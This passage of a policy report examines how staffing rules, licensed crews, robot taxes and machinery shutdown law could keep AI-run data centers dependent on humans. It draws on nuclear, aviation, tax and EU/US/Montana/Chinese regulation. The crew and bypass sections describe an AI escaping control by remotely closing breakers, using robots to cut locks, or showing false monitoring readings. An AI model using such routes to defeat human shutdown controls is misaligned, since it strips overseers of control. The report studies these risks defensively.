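In 2005 the NRC published guidance on how to review requests for smaller crews. The applicant has to show that its staffing plan and supporting analyses justify the exemption. To do this, it lists every task, decides whether a person or a machine will do it, estimates the workload in the hardest situations and tests real crews. NuScale built a simulator of its control room and ran crews through scenarios in which several reactors had problems at once. Observers measured the crews' workload, how well they understood the state of the plant, and whether they finished each task in time.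 The NRC first accepted six licensed operators per shift for all twelve reactors. In 2021 it accepted three, one fewer than a single conventional reactor needs.

The simulator tests persuaded the NRC largely because the reactors are designed to shut down and stay cool without operators, outside power or added water, so the three-person crew only had to handle the remaining tasks. Like the approval process for one-person trains, this test suits a safety rule but would defeat the purpose of a leverage law.

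Newer rules make smaller crews easier to get approved. In March 2026, the NRC announced Part 53, a licensing framework for advanced reactors (Nuclear News, *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*, 2026). It took effect on April 29, according to the American Nuclear Society. Its staffing section, *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2026), has each applicant propose its own staffing plan for the NRC to approve, rather than setting a fixed crew size.

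Part 53 has a separate category for plants that can control accidents without human action. Their operators can work under a general license instead of the traditional individual one, as the law firm Perkins Coie explains. The plant still needs enough operators to monitor its reactors continuously, and they must be able to start a shutdown immediately from wherever they work. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensee requirements* (2026), only licensed people may work the controls, but an automatic system may reject demands for power that the plant can't safely meet, in place of an operator.

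In May 2026 the NRC proposed another framework, Part 57, for microreactors and other low-risk designs, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). The NRC says the framework would allow remote and autonomous operation, and Power Magazine reports that one licensed operator might oversee a whole fleet. The proposal was apparently not final by late October. That month the NRC completed a different rule, its first major change to reactor rules under a presidential order to speed up licensing, according to gHale (2026), *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d*.

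Large reactors licensed under the older rules must still meet the crew sizes set in 1983 unless they get an exemption, so fixed numbers have lasted more than forty years where the technology changed slowly. Regulators moved away from fixed numbers once designers offered reactors that needed less human help. People can still shut down the newer reactors, but those reactors depend less on human operators.

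### One pilot awake

Airliner crews have shrunk too. Some long-range propeller planes carried five people in the cockpit, including a navigator and a radio operator. Early jets needed three. In 1981 a presidential task force concluded that new jets could fly safely with two pilots and no flight engineer. American rules now require at least two pilots on every scheduled airliner. European rules require two on all commercial jets and on most other commercial planes with more than nine passenger seats.

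Aircraft manufacturers want to let one pilot fly alone during the cruise, the long middle part of a flight, while the other sleeps. Long flights now carry a third or fourth pilot so the crew can take turns resting. The European pilots' association ECA says the plan is meant to extend the limits on how long a crew may fly, and that the industry's next step would be a single pilot for the whole flight.

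In *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) assessed extended minimum-crew operations (eMCOs) and single-pilot operations (SiPOs) for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Their project reviewed earlier research, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed pilots and ran experiments in Airbus A320 and A350 simulators. One pilot rested for up to two and a half hours, including time to wake up and be briefed.

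Fatigue was a serious problem for the pilot left at the controls. In one experiment, about 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep. They also reported being bored throughout. In the survey, pilots mentioned fatigue more often than any other kind of impairment.

A second pilot is also good at noticing when the first is ill. In a 1971 study of simulated subtle incapacitation, the other pilot took a minute and a half on average to notice, with times ranging from 30 seconds to four minutes. Rutten and colleagues found no device that could detect every kind of impairment as well as a person. Cabin crew could check the cockpit every 15 minutes, but they might arrive too late, and cargo planes often have no cabin crew.

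Grogginess can impair a pilot's thinking for up to 35 minutes after waking, and many pilots in the experiments found it hard to follow a fixed waiting period before helping. If the cabin suddenly lost pressure at 35,000 feet, a sleeping pilot would have perhaps 15 to 30 seconds to wake up and put on an oxygen mask. The pilot flying alone also can't leave the seat to use the toilet.

The workload was comfortable in normal flight but sometimes high when a complex system failed. During a simulated medical emergency, one pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport to divert to. The pilots found the mistake only after the other pilot returned.

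Some results were more favorable. Crews handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted rest as in normal flight. But the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire began, and the experiment had few participants. Rutten and colleagues concluded that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated", which doesn't prove that the idea is dangerous. They reached this conclusion partly because manufacturers hadn't disclosed the details of their planned cockpit systems.

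EASA then stopped work on the rules until manufacturers develop and test a "smart cockpit", according to AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*. Dubois writes in *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe* that related projects such as Airbus's DragonFly may remain research for some years.

The Federal Railroad Administration had to defend its rule requiring two-person train crews without data showing that such crews crash less often. In European aviation, anyone who wants to remove a pilot has to show that the flight will be as safe, so the pilot stays if the evidence is weak. A data center staffing rule would last longer if it put the burden of proof on the company that wanted fewer people.

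### A crew for a two-gigawatt data center

If a country applied this model to a 2 GW data center, about the size of Meta's Hyperion, the regulator would first have to decide how many people to require. *Minimum Staff Complement* (2011), a paper from Canada's nuclear regulator, describes a useful method. The company running the plant analyzes the worst events it might face, including ones that affect several reactors at once, and then tests whether the proposed crew can handle them.

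For a data center, a hard case is a loss of power across the whole site. Someone has to find the fault, isolate it, restart the cooling and bring the servers back in stages. If the site has four blocks of 500 MW, each with its own electrical and cooling equipment, a reasonable first guess is twelve people per shift:

- two senior operators and two operators for the control room, as for one reactor
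- one licensed electrician and one licensed cooling mechanic for each block

A simulator test could then show whether twelve is enough. All twelve should be on site, because the pilots' experience suggests that people woken at home would be slow to help.

The law would reserve certain actions for the crew and tie each one to something physical, so that software alone couldn't perform it.

| Action | Who may do it | Physical control |
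|---|---|---|
| Shut down a block | Any licensed person | A switch in the block and another in the control room |
| Restore power | A senior operator and the block's electrician together | Breakers that lock open and close only by hand |
| Admit replacement hardware | Two licensed people | A locked delivery bay where they check serial numbers |
| Authorize a robot repair | The block's electrician or mechanic | A key that releases the robot's tools for one job |

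Factories already use a simpler version. Before repairing a dangerous machine, American workers each put their own padlock on its power switch, and normally nobody else may remove it.

Each crew member would have to pass yearly drills on a simulator and in the building. The drills should include a site-wide power loss, a cooling failure in hot weather, a battery fire, a robot that ignores commands and monitoring software that displays false readings. Crews should also practice refusing a convincing forged order from the chief executive to restore power. A government agency would approve the exams, issue the licenses and place inspectors at the largest sites, as the NRC does at nuclear plants.

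### What the crew would cost

Nuclear plants typically rotate five or six crews to cover nights, weekends, holidays and training. Six crews of twelve make 72 people. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put the median pay of a nuclear reactor operator at about $123,000 in 2024. If each person cost $200,000 a year, including benefits and overtime, all 72 would cost $14.4 million a year.

American industrial customers paid an average of about 8 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2024, according to the US Energy Information Administration. At that price, 2 GW used around the clock costs $1.4 billion a year. The crew would cost about 1% as much as the power, and slightly less than 1% of all operating costs. Spending the same amount again on simulators, trainers and inspectors would bring the total to about 2% of the power bill. Some of the 72 crew members could come from the 500 permanent workers Meta has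 promised at Hyperion.

The table applies the same rule to smaller sites, each with one block and therefore six people per shift. The last column includes chips and buildings, at roughly $10 million per megawatt per year, the rate for a site like Hyperion.

| Site | Licensed staff | Yearly payroll | Share of power bill | Share of power, chips and buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 MW | 72 | $14.4 million | 1% | 0.07% |
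| 100 MW | 36 | $7.2 million | 10% | 0.7% |
| 20 MW | 36 | $7.2 million | 51% | 3.4% |

The rule costs the largest sites little but is a significant burden for a 20 MW site. A threshold of about 100 MW would avoid the heaviest burdens, provided the regulator counted neighboring sites with the same owner as one.

For a large site, delays could cost more than wages. The chips and buildings in a 500 MW block cost about $5 billion a year, or $570,000 an hour. If a block sat idle for an extra 25 hours a year waiting for licensed people, the delay would cost as much as the entire payroll. Companies would probably care more about how quickly the crew responded than about its size.

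### Keeping a bored crew competent

On most shifts, the control room crew would have little to do but watch. Airline pilots have the same problem. In 2009 the autopilot of Air France Flight 447 disconnected over the Atlantic after ice blocked the speed sensors. The crew put a flyable plane into a stall and never recovered, and all 228 people aboard died.

Without practice, some skills fade faster than others. In 2014 the psychologist Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without the computer and recognizing instrument failures. Similarly, an out-of-practice data center electrician would probably remember how to close a breaker but might forget how to tell whether closing it was safe.

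The obvious remedies are the NRC's requirements that operators work a minimum number of shifts each quarter and take repeated simulator tests. A data center's crew can also practice on real equipment, whereas rehearsing most reactor accidents on a real reactor would be too dangerous. Shutting down and restarting each block once a year, at four hours per exercise, would cost about $9 million in lost computing time.

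People also defer to machines that are usually right. In a 1998 simulator study, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues gave professional pilots a false message that an engine was on fire. All of them shut the engine down, though other instruments showed it was running normally.

At Three Mile Island, a light showed that the stuck valve had received the signal to close, and operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. Part 53 now requires plants to show the actual position of important valves. Meters wired directly to a data center's breakers and pumps would let the crew check what the management software displayed, but only if the crew looked at them.

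Robot repairs are a harder problem because there would be so many. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, unexpected faults interrupted the work about eight times a day. At that rate, a site with a million chips would have about 470 faults a day. If every fault needed a robot, each of the eight electricians and mechanics on a 12-hour shift would approve about 30 repairs, or one every 24 minutes. After a few months of sensible requests, many of these workers would start approving them without reading them.

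Airport security software tests screeners by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of bags and recording whether they notice. Inspectors could plant bad repair requests in the same way, such as one asking a robot to connect unregistered servers. If one request in 300 were planted, each reviewer would see one about every ten shifts. Reviewers who kept missing them would need retraining.

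### Keeping the crew from being bypassed

Reactor operators are hard to bypass mostly because the NRC punishes companies that run plants without them. Punishment wouldn't deter an AI system that had escaped human control, so a data center crew would also need physical control. If software could close the breakers remotely, the licensed electrician couldn't keep the power off. The electrician would have only slightly more control if a robot could enter the electrical room and turn the handle or cut off the lock. A staffing rule therefore needs a second rule that keeps capable robots away from the power and cooling controls.

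Companies could also dismiss crew members who refused to cooperate. Under Part 55, a license expires when the operator leaves the job or when the company decides the operator no longer needs it. This makes sense for a license to run one particular plant, but it lets an employer end an operator's authority. American law forbids nuclear employers to punish workers for raising safety concerns. A data center law could go further by requiring the regulator to review a dismissal before anyone restarted equipment the dismissed person had shut down.

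A single person could also be bribed, threatened or dangerous. In 2015 a Germanwings copilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and crashed the plane, killing all 150 people aboard. EASA recommended keeping two people in the cockpit at all times, but the next year it let airlines decide based on their own risk assessments. Requiring two people to restore power gives some protection against bribery and threats. Letting one person shut down a block creates an opportunity for sabotage, but an unnecessary shutdown is usually much less harmful than a plane crash.

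The crew would have little immediate leverage if it could only refuse to restart equipment. Suppose each block has a fault once every 60 days on average and then stays down until the crew restores power. If everyone walked out, about half the blocks would still be running after 42 days and 22% after 90. The owner could weaken the crew's leverage further, without cutting staff, by adding spare power lines and cooling pumps so that these faults happened less often. If they came less than once every 130 days on average, more than half the site's capacity would probably still be running after 90 days.

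A shutdown switch solves the timing problem, because the crew can stop a block at once and then decline to restart it. The switch has to cut the power directly, since software could ignore a shutdown request. Backup generators and batteries must not restore the power.

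## Robot taxes and smaller tax breaks for automation

A robot tax makes machines more expensive relative to workers but still lets a company replace anyone, unlike a staffing rule, which forbids the company to replace certain workers.

### The effect on payback

Suppose a robot costs $100,000 and needs $10,000 a year in power and repairs. It replaces a worker who costs the employer $50,000 a year, so it saves $40,000 a year and pays for itself in two and a half years. With taxes, the payback time in years is

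T = K(1 + t) / (w − m − a),

where K is the robot's price, t is the rate of tax on the purchase, w is the worker's yearly cost, m is the robot's yearly running cost and a is any yearly tax on the robot.

| Tax | Price including tax | Yearly saving | Payback |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100,000 | $40,000 | 2.5 years |
| 5% of the price | $105,000 | $40,000 | 2.6 years |
| $12,750 a year | $100,000 | $27,250 | 3.7 years |
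| 100% of the price | $200,000 | $40,000 | 5 years |

The yearly tax in the table is 25.5% of the worker's cost, about the US tax rate on labor. A company that wants its money back within three years would still buy the robot under the 5% tax, but not under the two heavier ones.

Falling robot prices eventually cancel out a fixed tax. If prices fall by 20% a year, the 5% tax delays a purchase by less than three months. The yearly tax delays it by about 21 months and the 100% tax by about three years.

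### Taxing robots, output or neither

A tax on robots is the simplest idea, but it needs a legal definition of a robot. Its effect also depends on how the government charges it, because a flat fee per machine favors fewer, more capable robots, as a flat permit price does, while a tax set as a percentage of the robot's price does not.

A tax on automated output would apply to what machines produce, including robots already in use, and the bill would rise if a software update made them more productive. It would be hard to decide how much of a car the robots made. One rough method is to tax what a company has left after paying for supplies and wages. At a 5% rate, replacing the $50,000 worker would add $2,000 a year to the company's tax bill. But this tax would also fall on income from patents, buildings and brand names.

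The third option is to remove tax breaks for investment in machines. Tax offices already sort equipment into categories, so nobody has to define a robot. However, tractors and hospital scanners would also cost more, and a government can't take this approach any further once it has removed the whole tax break.

### Proposals since 2017

In February 2017 Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, suggested taxing a robot about as heavily as the worker it replaces. He thought it reasonable to slow automation somewhat while society adjusted. The same week, the European Parliament voted 396 to 123 to pass a report on robot law by Mady Delvaux, a member from Luxembourg, but rejected the idea, raised in her draft, of taxing robots to help displaced workers.

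*Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017) mentions South Korea as a country that has put policies of this kind into practice. The paper's VoxEU summary adds "to some extent", a necessary qualification because South Korea never taxed robots. It let companies subtract part of their spending on productivity-raising equipment from their tax bills, and from 2018 it reduced this credit. The rate fell from 3% to 1% for large companies and from 5% to 3% for mid-sized ones, and stayed at 7% for small ones. On a $100,000 robot, the cut costs a large company $2,000, which lengthens the payback in the example by 18 days. The government temporarily raised the credit again in 2020 to encourage investment, and South Korean factories kept adding robots throughout. The case therefore provides almost no evidence about what a substantial robot tax would do.

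Senator Bernie Sanders took up the idea in October 2025. The Senate HELP Committee minority staff's *The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers* (2025), a report he commissioned, calls for an excise tax on AI and automation, with the revenue going to the workers they displace. It sets no rate and doesn't define what the tax would cover. Its headline forecast, that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years, relies on ChatGPT's assessments of job descriptions, which are weak evidence. Sanders promised a bill, though not immediately, according to the Washington Examiner's *Sanders plans ‘robot tax’ legislation to save jobs from AI* (2025).

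Six months later OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published a 13-page policy paper that also raised the idea. In a sentence that Fortune (2026) quotes in full, the paper suggests higher taxes on capital gains, corporate income or lasting profits from AI, and "exploring new approaches such as taxes related to automated labor". This is much less than a proposal for a robot tax, since it doesn't specify the rate or whether the tax would fall on robots, software or profits. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the web page that introduces the paper, calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". Axios' *OpenAI proposes new AI doom scenario* (2026) judged many of them politically implausible unless AI causes severe disruption.

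OpenAI says it worries that if wages shrink, so will the taxes that pay for programs such as Social Security and Medicaid. Individual income and payroll taxes made up 84% of federal revenue in 2024, according to RAND's *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*. Some of that came from investment income, so the share at risk is a little lower. Rebelo and colleagues reject the revenue argument, at least in their model, where automation raises output and total tax revenue.

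A tax meant to raise money also works differently from one meant to slow automation. It raises the most when companies still buy many robots, and would raise nothing if it stopped them from buying any.

### The American write-off

The United States has meanwhile made automation cheaper. When a company buys a machine, it can deduct the price from its taxable profit, normally over several years. A 2017 law let companies deduct the whole price of most equipment at once. The share they could deduct at once began to shrink in 2023 and had fallen to 40% by early 2025. In July 2025 Congress permanently restored the full deduction and added a temporary one for new factory buildings. The Senate staff report estimates that the expanded deductions will cost $360 billion over ten years.

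At the federal corporate tax rate of 21%, deducting a $100,000 robot saves $21,000 in tax. If the company has to spread the deduction over five equal yearly installments, starting now, and discounts future money at 8% a year, the saving is worth only $18,100. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, capture the effect on a machine's cost with the factor

(1 − αu) / (1 − u),

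where u is the corporate tax rate and α is the present value of the deductions as a share of the price. With an immediate write-off α is 1, so the factor is 1 and the corporate tax adds nothing to the cost of the machine. With the five installments α is 0.86 and the factor is 1.037. Ending the immediate write-off would therefore have about the same effect as a 3.7% tax on robots. If the company borrows to buy the machine, it can deduct the interest too, and the tax system may end up subsidizing the purchase.

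Servers qualify for the immediate write-off, as robots do. For a $100 billion data center, it would be worth up to $2.9 billion more than deducting the cost in installments. That is nearly 40 years of pay for Hyperion's 500 permanent workers. Sanders's staff propose abolishing fast write-offs, and expect this to raise about $1.5 trillion over ten years. This is the most practical part of their plan, because it changes rules that tax offices already apply.

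### Light taxes on machines, heavy taxes on wages

A full write-off lets companies deduct equipment and software immediately, as they already do wages, but labor is still taxed more heavily because governments also take payroll and income tax from wages. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that these taxes add up to an effective rate of 25.5% on American labor, or 33.5% if one counts the benefits people lose when they take a job. The effective tax on the return from equipment and software fell from about 20% in 2000 to 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 law. Now that the full write-off is back, the rate is probably close to 5% again.

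To see what this does, they model an economy as a list of tasks, ordered by how much better people are at them than machines. Companies use machines for each task until a worker would be cheaper. The model also assumes that employment is too low even before taxes, because people who lose a job earn less long afterward, a loss the researchers set at 15%. In the model, labor and capital respond about equally to taxes. A 1% rise in what people keep after tax increases the supply of labor by 0.7% and of capital by 0.65%.

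Under these assumptions, the best tax rates are about 18% on labor and 27% on capital. Switching to them would raise employment by 4% and shrink the range of automated tasks by 4.1%. With those rates in place, no automation tax is needed. If the existing rates can't change, the best policy is an automation tax of 10.15%, so that a company automates a task only if that cuts the task's cost by more than 10.15%. This tax would raise employment by 1.14% and lower output by 0.1%.

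Output barely falls because the tax stops only automation that was barely profitable. If replacing a worker would have saved a company 2%, the company loses very little by not doing it, and the worker keeps a job. But the benefit to people is small, equivalent to a 0.09% rise in consumption, and the range of automated tasks shrinks by only about 3%.

Lawrence Katz, a labor economist who commented on the paper, doubted that a tax office could tell which machines replace people in marginal tasks, and said companies would relabel their equipment to avoid the tax. He also cited French evidence that automation increases employment in industries facing foreign competition, so a tax could reduce employment there. ITIF, a Washington think tank that favors faster innovation, opposes the whole approach. Its *The Case Against Taxing Robots* (2019) argues against taxes on capital equipment generally.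 ITIF (2020) disputes an MIT report's comparison of the taxes on labor and machinery, and argues that higher taxes on machinery would hold back wages.

The evidence that America taxes equipment lightly is stronger than the evidence for any particular automation tax. The evidence on current taxes comes mostly from tax records, while the case for a new tax depends on how much people and investors respond to taxes over decades, which economists find hard to measure.

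### Small taxes that fade

Two other models are about inequality. In both, the government taxes people according to their income but can't tell what kind of worker each person is, and the question is whether a robot tax can help.

Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, allow for many kinds of workers and assume competitive markets and a single income tax schedule for everyone. Their formula for the best robot tax needs only the effect of robots on wages at each level of income, which they take from American data, so they don't model what robots do in a factory. If robots lower wages at the bottom more than at the top, a small robot tax narrows the gap in pre-tax wages. According to MIT's *Should we tax robots?*, the best tax is between 1% and 3.7% of a robot's value.

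The tax is small because it also makes production less efficient, and the income tax already does most of the redistribution. In a simpler version of the model, the best tax on robots falls as they improve, even though better robots increase inequality.

Rebelo and colleagues divide workers into those in routine jobs, whom robots replace, and those in other jobs, whom robots make more productive. People choose their kind of job once, before they start work, and robots get cheaper every decade. The government would like to give routine workers more money, but if it is too generous, better-paid people will work fewer hours to qualify for the same help. Taxing robots raises routine wages relative to other wages, which gives better-paid people less reason to cut their hours.

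In the 2020 version of the paper, the best robot tax is 5.1% in the decade from 2018, 2.2% in the next and 0.6% in the third. It then drops to zero, because by then the workers who chose routine jobs before the policy began have retired. Younger people can still choose other jobs, and protecting routine wages would discourage them from doing that. The American tax system already amounts to a robot tax of 1.8%, so from 2028 the best policy in the model is almost no increase. The researchers also warn that each later government would be tempted to tax robots again to help the routine workers of its own time, so the plan works only if governments can commit to ending the tax.

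### Workers who cannot borrow

In *Inefficient Automation*, Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi make a stronger case for slowing automation. They assume that displaced workers take a long time to move into new jobs and can't borrow much in the meantime. Companies ignore this when they decide how fast to automate.

Suppose automation costs a worker $20,000 a year for two years while she retrains, then raises her pay by $5,000 a year for twenty years. At a 4% interest rate, which a large company might pay, she comes out about $25,000 ahead in today's money. If she can borrow only on a credit card at 20%, she ends up about $14,000 worse off. Companies are investing in automation without accounting for the many workers who can't wait for its benefits.

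Slowing automation can therefore make the economy more efficient even if the government doesn't care about inequality. In a 2022 version of the paper, Beraja and Zorzi put the welfare gain at 4%, far more than in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, and found that slowing automation still helped when the government provided generous social insurance. The argument would no longer hold if displaced workers could borrow freely or found new jobs immediately. It also supports only a temporary slowdown, because it assumes that displaced workers eventually find better work, which would be false if robots could do the new jobs too.

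### A harm the models leave out

In all four models, robots hurt people only by lowering their wages or taking their jobs. The economists were studying how to share the gains from machines that stay under their owners' control, so they left out the risk that AI escapes human control. But if a company's robots make AI less dependent on people, the added risk falls almost entirely on people outside the company. Economists usually recommend taxing this kind of harm, such as pollution, by the amount of damage it does to others.

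Let p(N) be the probability of a catastrophe when there are N robots, and let D be its cost in money. The extra tax on one more robot should be

D × p′(N),

where p′(N) is the rise in probability that the robot causes. American agencies value preventing one death at roughly $10 million, which puts the lives of 340 million Americans at $3.4 quadrillion. If ten million more robots raised the chance of everyone's death by a tenth of a percentage point, the tax would be $340,000 per robot. If they raised it by a hundredth as much, the tax would be $3,400, which is within the range that Costinot and Werning recommend for a $100,000 robot. Nobody knows which number is closer, so the formula can't settle the rate. It does show that even a small risk of this kind could outweigh everything in the existing models.

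Rebelo and colleagues phase the tax out as older workers retire, and in a variant of their model with a fixed payment to every household, a robot tax is worthwhile only while automation is partial. A tax to preserve human leverage would instead have to rise as AI came closer to self-sufficiency. It would also have to apply mainly to robots that repair power plants, fabs and data centers. These robots are easier to target than Katz's marginal tasks, because an inspector can see where a robot works.

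Those sites would be the hardest to deter, though. If 500 robots at $100,000 each saved Hyperion $200 million a year in downtime, they would pay for themselves in three months. Even with a tax of $340,000 per robot, that would take only about 13 months. Keeping robots out of shops and restaurants would take a much lower tax than keeping them out of the data center.

### Fixing the price or the number

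With a tax, the government sets the price and companies decide how many robots to buy. Suppose they would buy a million a year at $100,000 each, but only 250,000 at $200,000. A 100% tax would cut sales to 250,000. If manufacturers later halved the pre-tax price, the same tax would bring the price companies pay back to $100,000, and sales would return to a million. To keep sales at 250,000, the government would have to raise the tax to 300%. A cap would have held sales at 250,000 throughout, while the price of a permit rose from $100,000 to $150,000.

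A government could adjust the tax every year, but it would be reacting to last year's sales in a market that might be growing several-fold a year. It would also set the rate without knowing how much companies were willing to pay. If Binder is right, even a 900% tax on robots and chips would barely slow an industrial explosion.

The economist Martin Weitzman worked out in 1974 when a tax is better than a limit on quantity. Applied to robots, his formula for the advantage of a tax is

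A = σ²(c − b) / (2c²).

Here σ² measures how uncertain the government is about what restraint will cost. As companies give up more robots, the cost of giving up one more rises at rate c, and the safety benefit of doing so falls at rate b. A tax is better if c is larger than b, and a cap is better if b is larger.

While AI is far from self-sufficient, one robot more or less hardly changes the risk, so b is small and a tax is better, because a cap set far too low would lose a lot of useful work. Near the point of self-sufficiency, b could be very large, because the robots that take AI past that point matter far more than earlier or later ones. Getting the number of robots wrong would then be much worse than getting the price wrong, so a cap would be safer.

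Since nobody knows where that point is, a government might want both. It could cap the number of robots and refuse to sell permits below a minimum price, as California does in its carbon market. The minimum price would act as a tax when demand was weak. If better software suddenly made robots far more valuable, the cap would still limit their number, and the legislature wouldn't have to raise a tax rate first.

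## Machinery safety law and mandatory shutdown controls

Machinery safety law affects how manufacturers build each robot, while taxes and caps affect how many robots companies buy. The law already requires stop buttons on most dangerous machines, so a government that wanted stronger shutdown controls could extend rules that engineers and inspectors know well.

A shutdown control makes AI easier to stop but no more dependent on people, so the power it gives them differs from technicians' power to refuse to make repairs. For example, a factory whose robots do all their own repairs can still have an effective off switch.

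### Europe's new machinery rules

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) will replace a 2006 directive on January 20, 2027. The regulation covers almost any powered device with a moving part, including a robot body that lacks only its software. It also covers machines that a company builds for its own use, so a factory whose robots made more robots for the same factory would have to comply. It excludes cars, military machines, most computers and most electrical switchgear. In a data center, it would therefore cover the repair robots but not the servers or the switches that cut their power.

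Manufacturers check most machines themselves. They compare the design with the regulation's safety requirements, keep a technical file and attach the CE mark. An annex lists riskier types of machine. An outside body must always examine the design of some of these, and must examine the others only if the manufacturer hasn't followed officially recognized standards.

Humanoids are not on the list, but the European Commission could add them without a whole new law. A type of machine with serious inherent risk belongs in the stricter group if, for example, no recognized standards cover it or nobody is sure how to assess its risks. Both seem true of humanoids. The Commission has to judge the risk by how likely and how severe the harm to people would be, using evidence such as accident records. This works for injuries such as crushed hands but works badly for a gradual loss of human leverage, which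 would not show up in accident records.

Most machines must have an emergency stop that people can see and reach quickly. It must work in every operating mode. The machine must stay stopped until someone releases the control, and even then it must not restart without a separate command.

Autonomous mobile machines, such as driverless carts, generally also need a supervisory function, a remote link that shows a person what the machine is doing and warns of danger. The supervisor can use it only to stop the machine, start it or send it to a safe position. Manufacturers must design the machine so that it can't run unless this function is active. For people who want to keep control of robots, this is the most useful rule in the regulation. However, supervision doesn't have to be continuous, and the regulation sets no limit on how many machines one person may supervise.

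The regulation also bars software that changes its own behavior from taking a machine beyond its defined task and area of movement, and it requires that people be able to correct the machine at any time. CEMA, an association of European farm machinery makers, points out that software that makes safety decisions has to store data on each one. An outside body must examine any safety function that relies on self-changing machine learning. A company can avoid this examination by using AI to control a robot's hands and legs and a simple conventional circuit for the emergency stop. That is a good incentive, since the simple circuit is also harder for the AI to interfere with.

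The "defined task" is the weak point because the manufacturer defines it, and the maker of a general-purpose robot will define it broadly. Later software changes count as a substantial modification only if the manufacturer didn't plan them and they create enough new danger to require extra protection. An update that enabled a humanoid robot to service a power plant safely would probably not count as one.

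National governments can add rules to protect workers who use machines, but they can't keep a compliant machine off the market for reasons the regulation already covers. A country that wanted to keep dexterous robots out of its power stations would need grounds other than machine safety.

### Robots that fall when they stop

Engineers usually meet such requirements by following technical standards, many of them from ISO. ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, was revised in 2025, but it deals mainly with fixed-base arms. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) describes a guide to five ISO texts on humanoid and legged robots, none of which ISO had published by late September. The most relevant to factories, ISO 25785-1, covers industrial robots that must balance actively. It had no announced publication date. A new edition of ISO 13482, for service robots, was in its final approval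 stage.

An emergency stop is much harder to design for a robot that has to balance. A conventional robot arm can lock its brakes and cut the power. A two-legged robot stays upright only by constantly adjusting its joints, so if it loses power it falls, and it may land on the person who pressed the button. It could kneel first, but that takes time and working software. Until standards for these robots appear, each manufacturer has to make its own case that its solution is safe.

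### American workplaces

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has no standard specifically for robots. It relies on general rules about guarding machinery and on every employer's duty to remove recognized hazards that could kill or seriously injure workers. The industry's voluntary standard, R15.06, provides much of the detail.

A shutdown law could copy a principle from OSHA's rule on locking out machines before repair, which requires workers to cut off the energy with something that physically blocks it, such as a breaker or a valve. A push button doesn't count, because it only sends a signal to the control system, which may be what has failed.

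But this rule protects employees, not robots. If a robot does the repair while everyone stays outside the room, nobody needs protection and the company saves the time spent on locks. Safety law therefore gives companies another reason to replace the repair crews whose work AI depends on.

### The clause that Montana deleted

Montana requires a risk management policy for infrastructure that AI controls, but not an off switch. Under the original bill, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*, whoever deployed the AI would have needed the ability to disable its control and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time". The Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) records the amendment that replaced this shutdown requirement with the risk management policy, which the bill's sponsor, Senator Daniel Zolnikov, requested. The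 governor signed the bill on April 16, 2025, according to the Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). The tracker still lists the bill under its old description, which is partly why Montana is sometimes said to require an off switch.

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires very little of companies that use AI to control critical facilities. If the AI makes or substantially shapes a "consequential decision", the company must write a reasonable policy after deploying the system. The policy must take account of a recognized framework, though a plan prepared under federal rules also meets the requirement. The act doesn't define a consequential decision, and it sets no deadline or penalty.

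The rest of the act makes shutdown rules harder to pass. State and local restrictions on the lawful private use of computing must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Counties and state agencies would have to meet this test, though a later legislature could repeal it.

Even the deleted clause would have returned control of a dam or power grid to human operators without turning off the AI. Similarly, once the EU AI Act's rules on high-risk systems apply, people must be able to use a stop button or something equivalent to interrupt AI that serves as a safety component in, for example, electricity or water supply.

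### China's planned standards

On December 2, 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology proposed nine mandatory standards for humanoid robots. Its notice, *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026), invites comments from December 3 to 9 on the plan to write them, so the requirements could still change a great deal.

One of the nine, an ethics standard, would require a humanoid to identify itself as a robot for as long as it is on and to carry a tamper-proof identifier so that investigators could trace an incident to whoever was responsible, according to Stan (2026), in *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions*. The switch in the title turns off the robot's emotional mode, which simulates feelings and companionship, but not the robot itself. The aim is to keep people from becoming emotionally dependent on machines in homes, nurseries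 and care homes.

The identifier matters more for human leverage than the switch does, because a cap on robots needs a reliable registry. A national mandate would reach far more robots than the voluntary platform in Beijing, though it would cover only humanoids. The identifier also wouldn't stop a machine. The other eight standards cover subjects such as electrical and mechanical safety, cryptography, data recording and management of the whole machine. Some of them might eventually include a stop control.

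Separate guidelines from China's science ministry call for people to be able to take over a robot and suspend, adjust or terminate its operation, as Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026) reports. Developers of robots that keep learning should set up dedicated human supervision and specify when a person must confirm a decision, according to 温 (2026) in *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发*. The ministry issued the guidelines only for researchers' reference, as 谷 (2026) notes in *智能机器人研发迎伦理指引 确保人类拥有必要干预和最终控制能力*.

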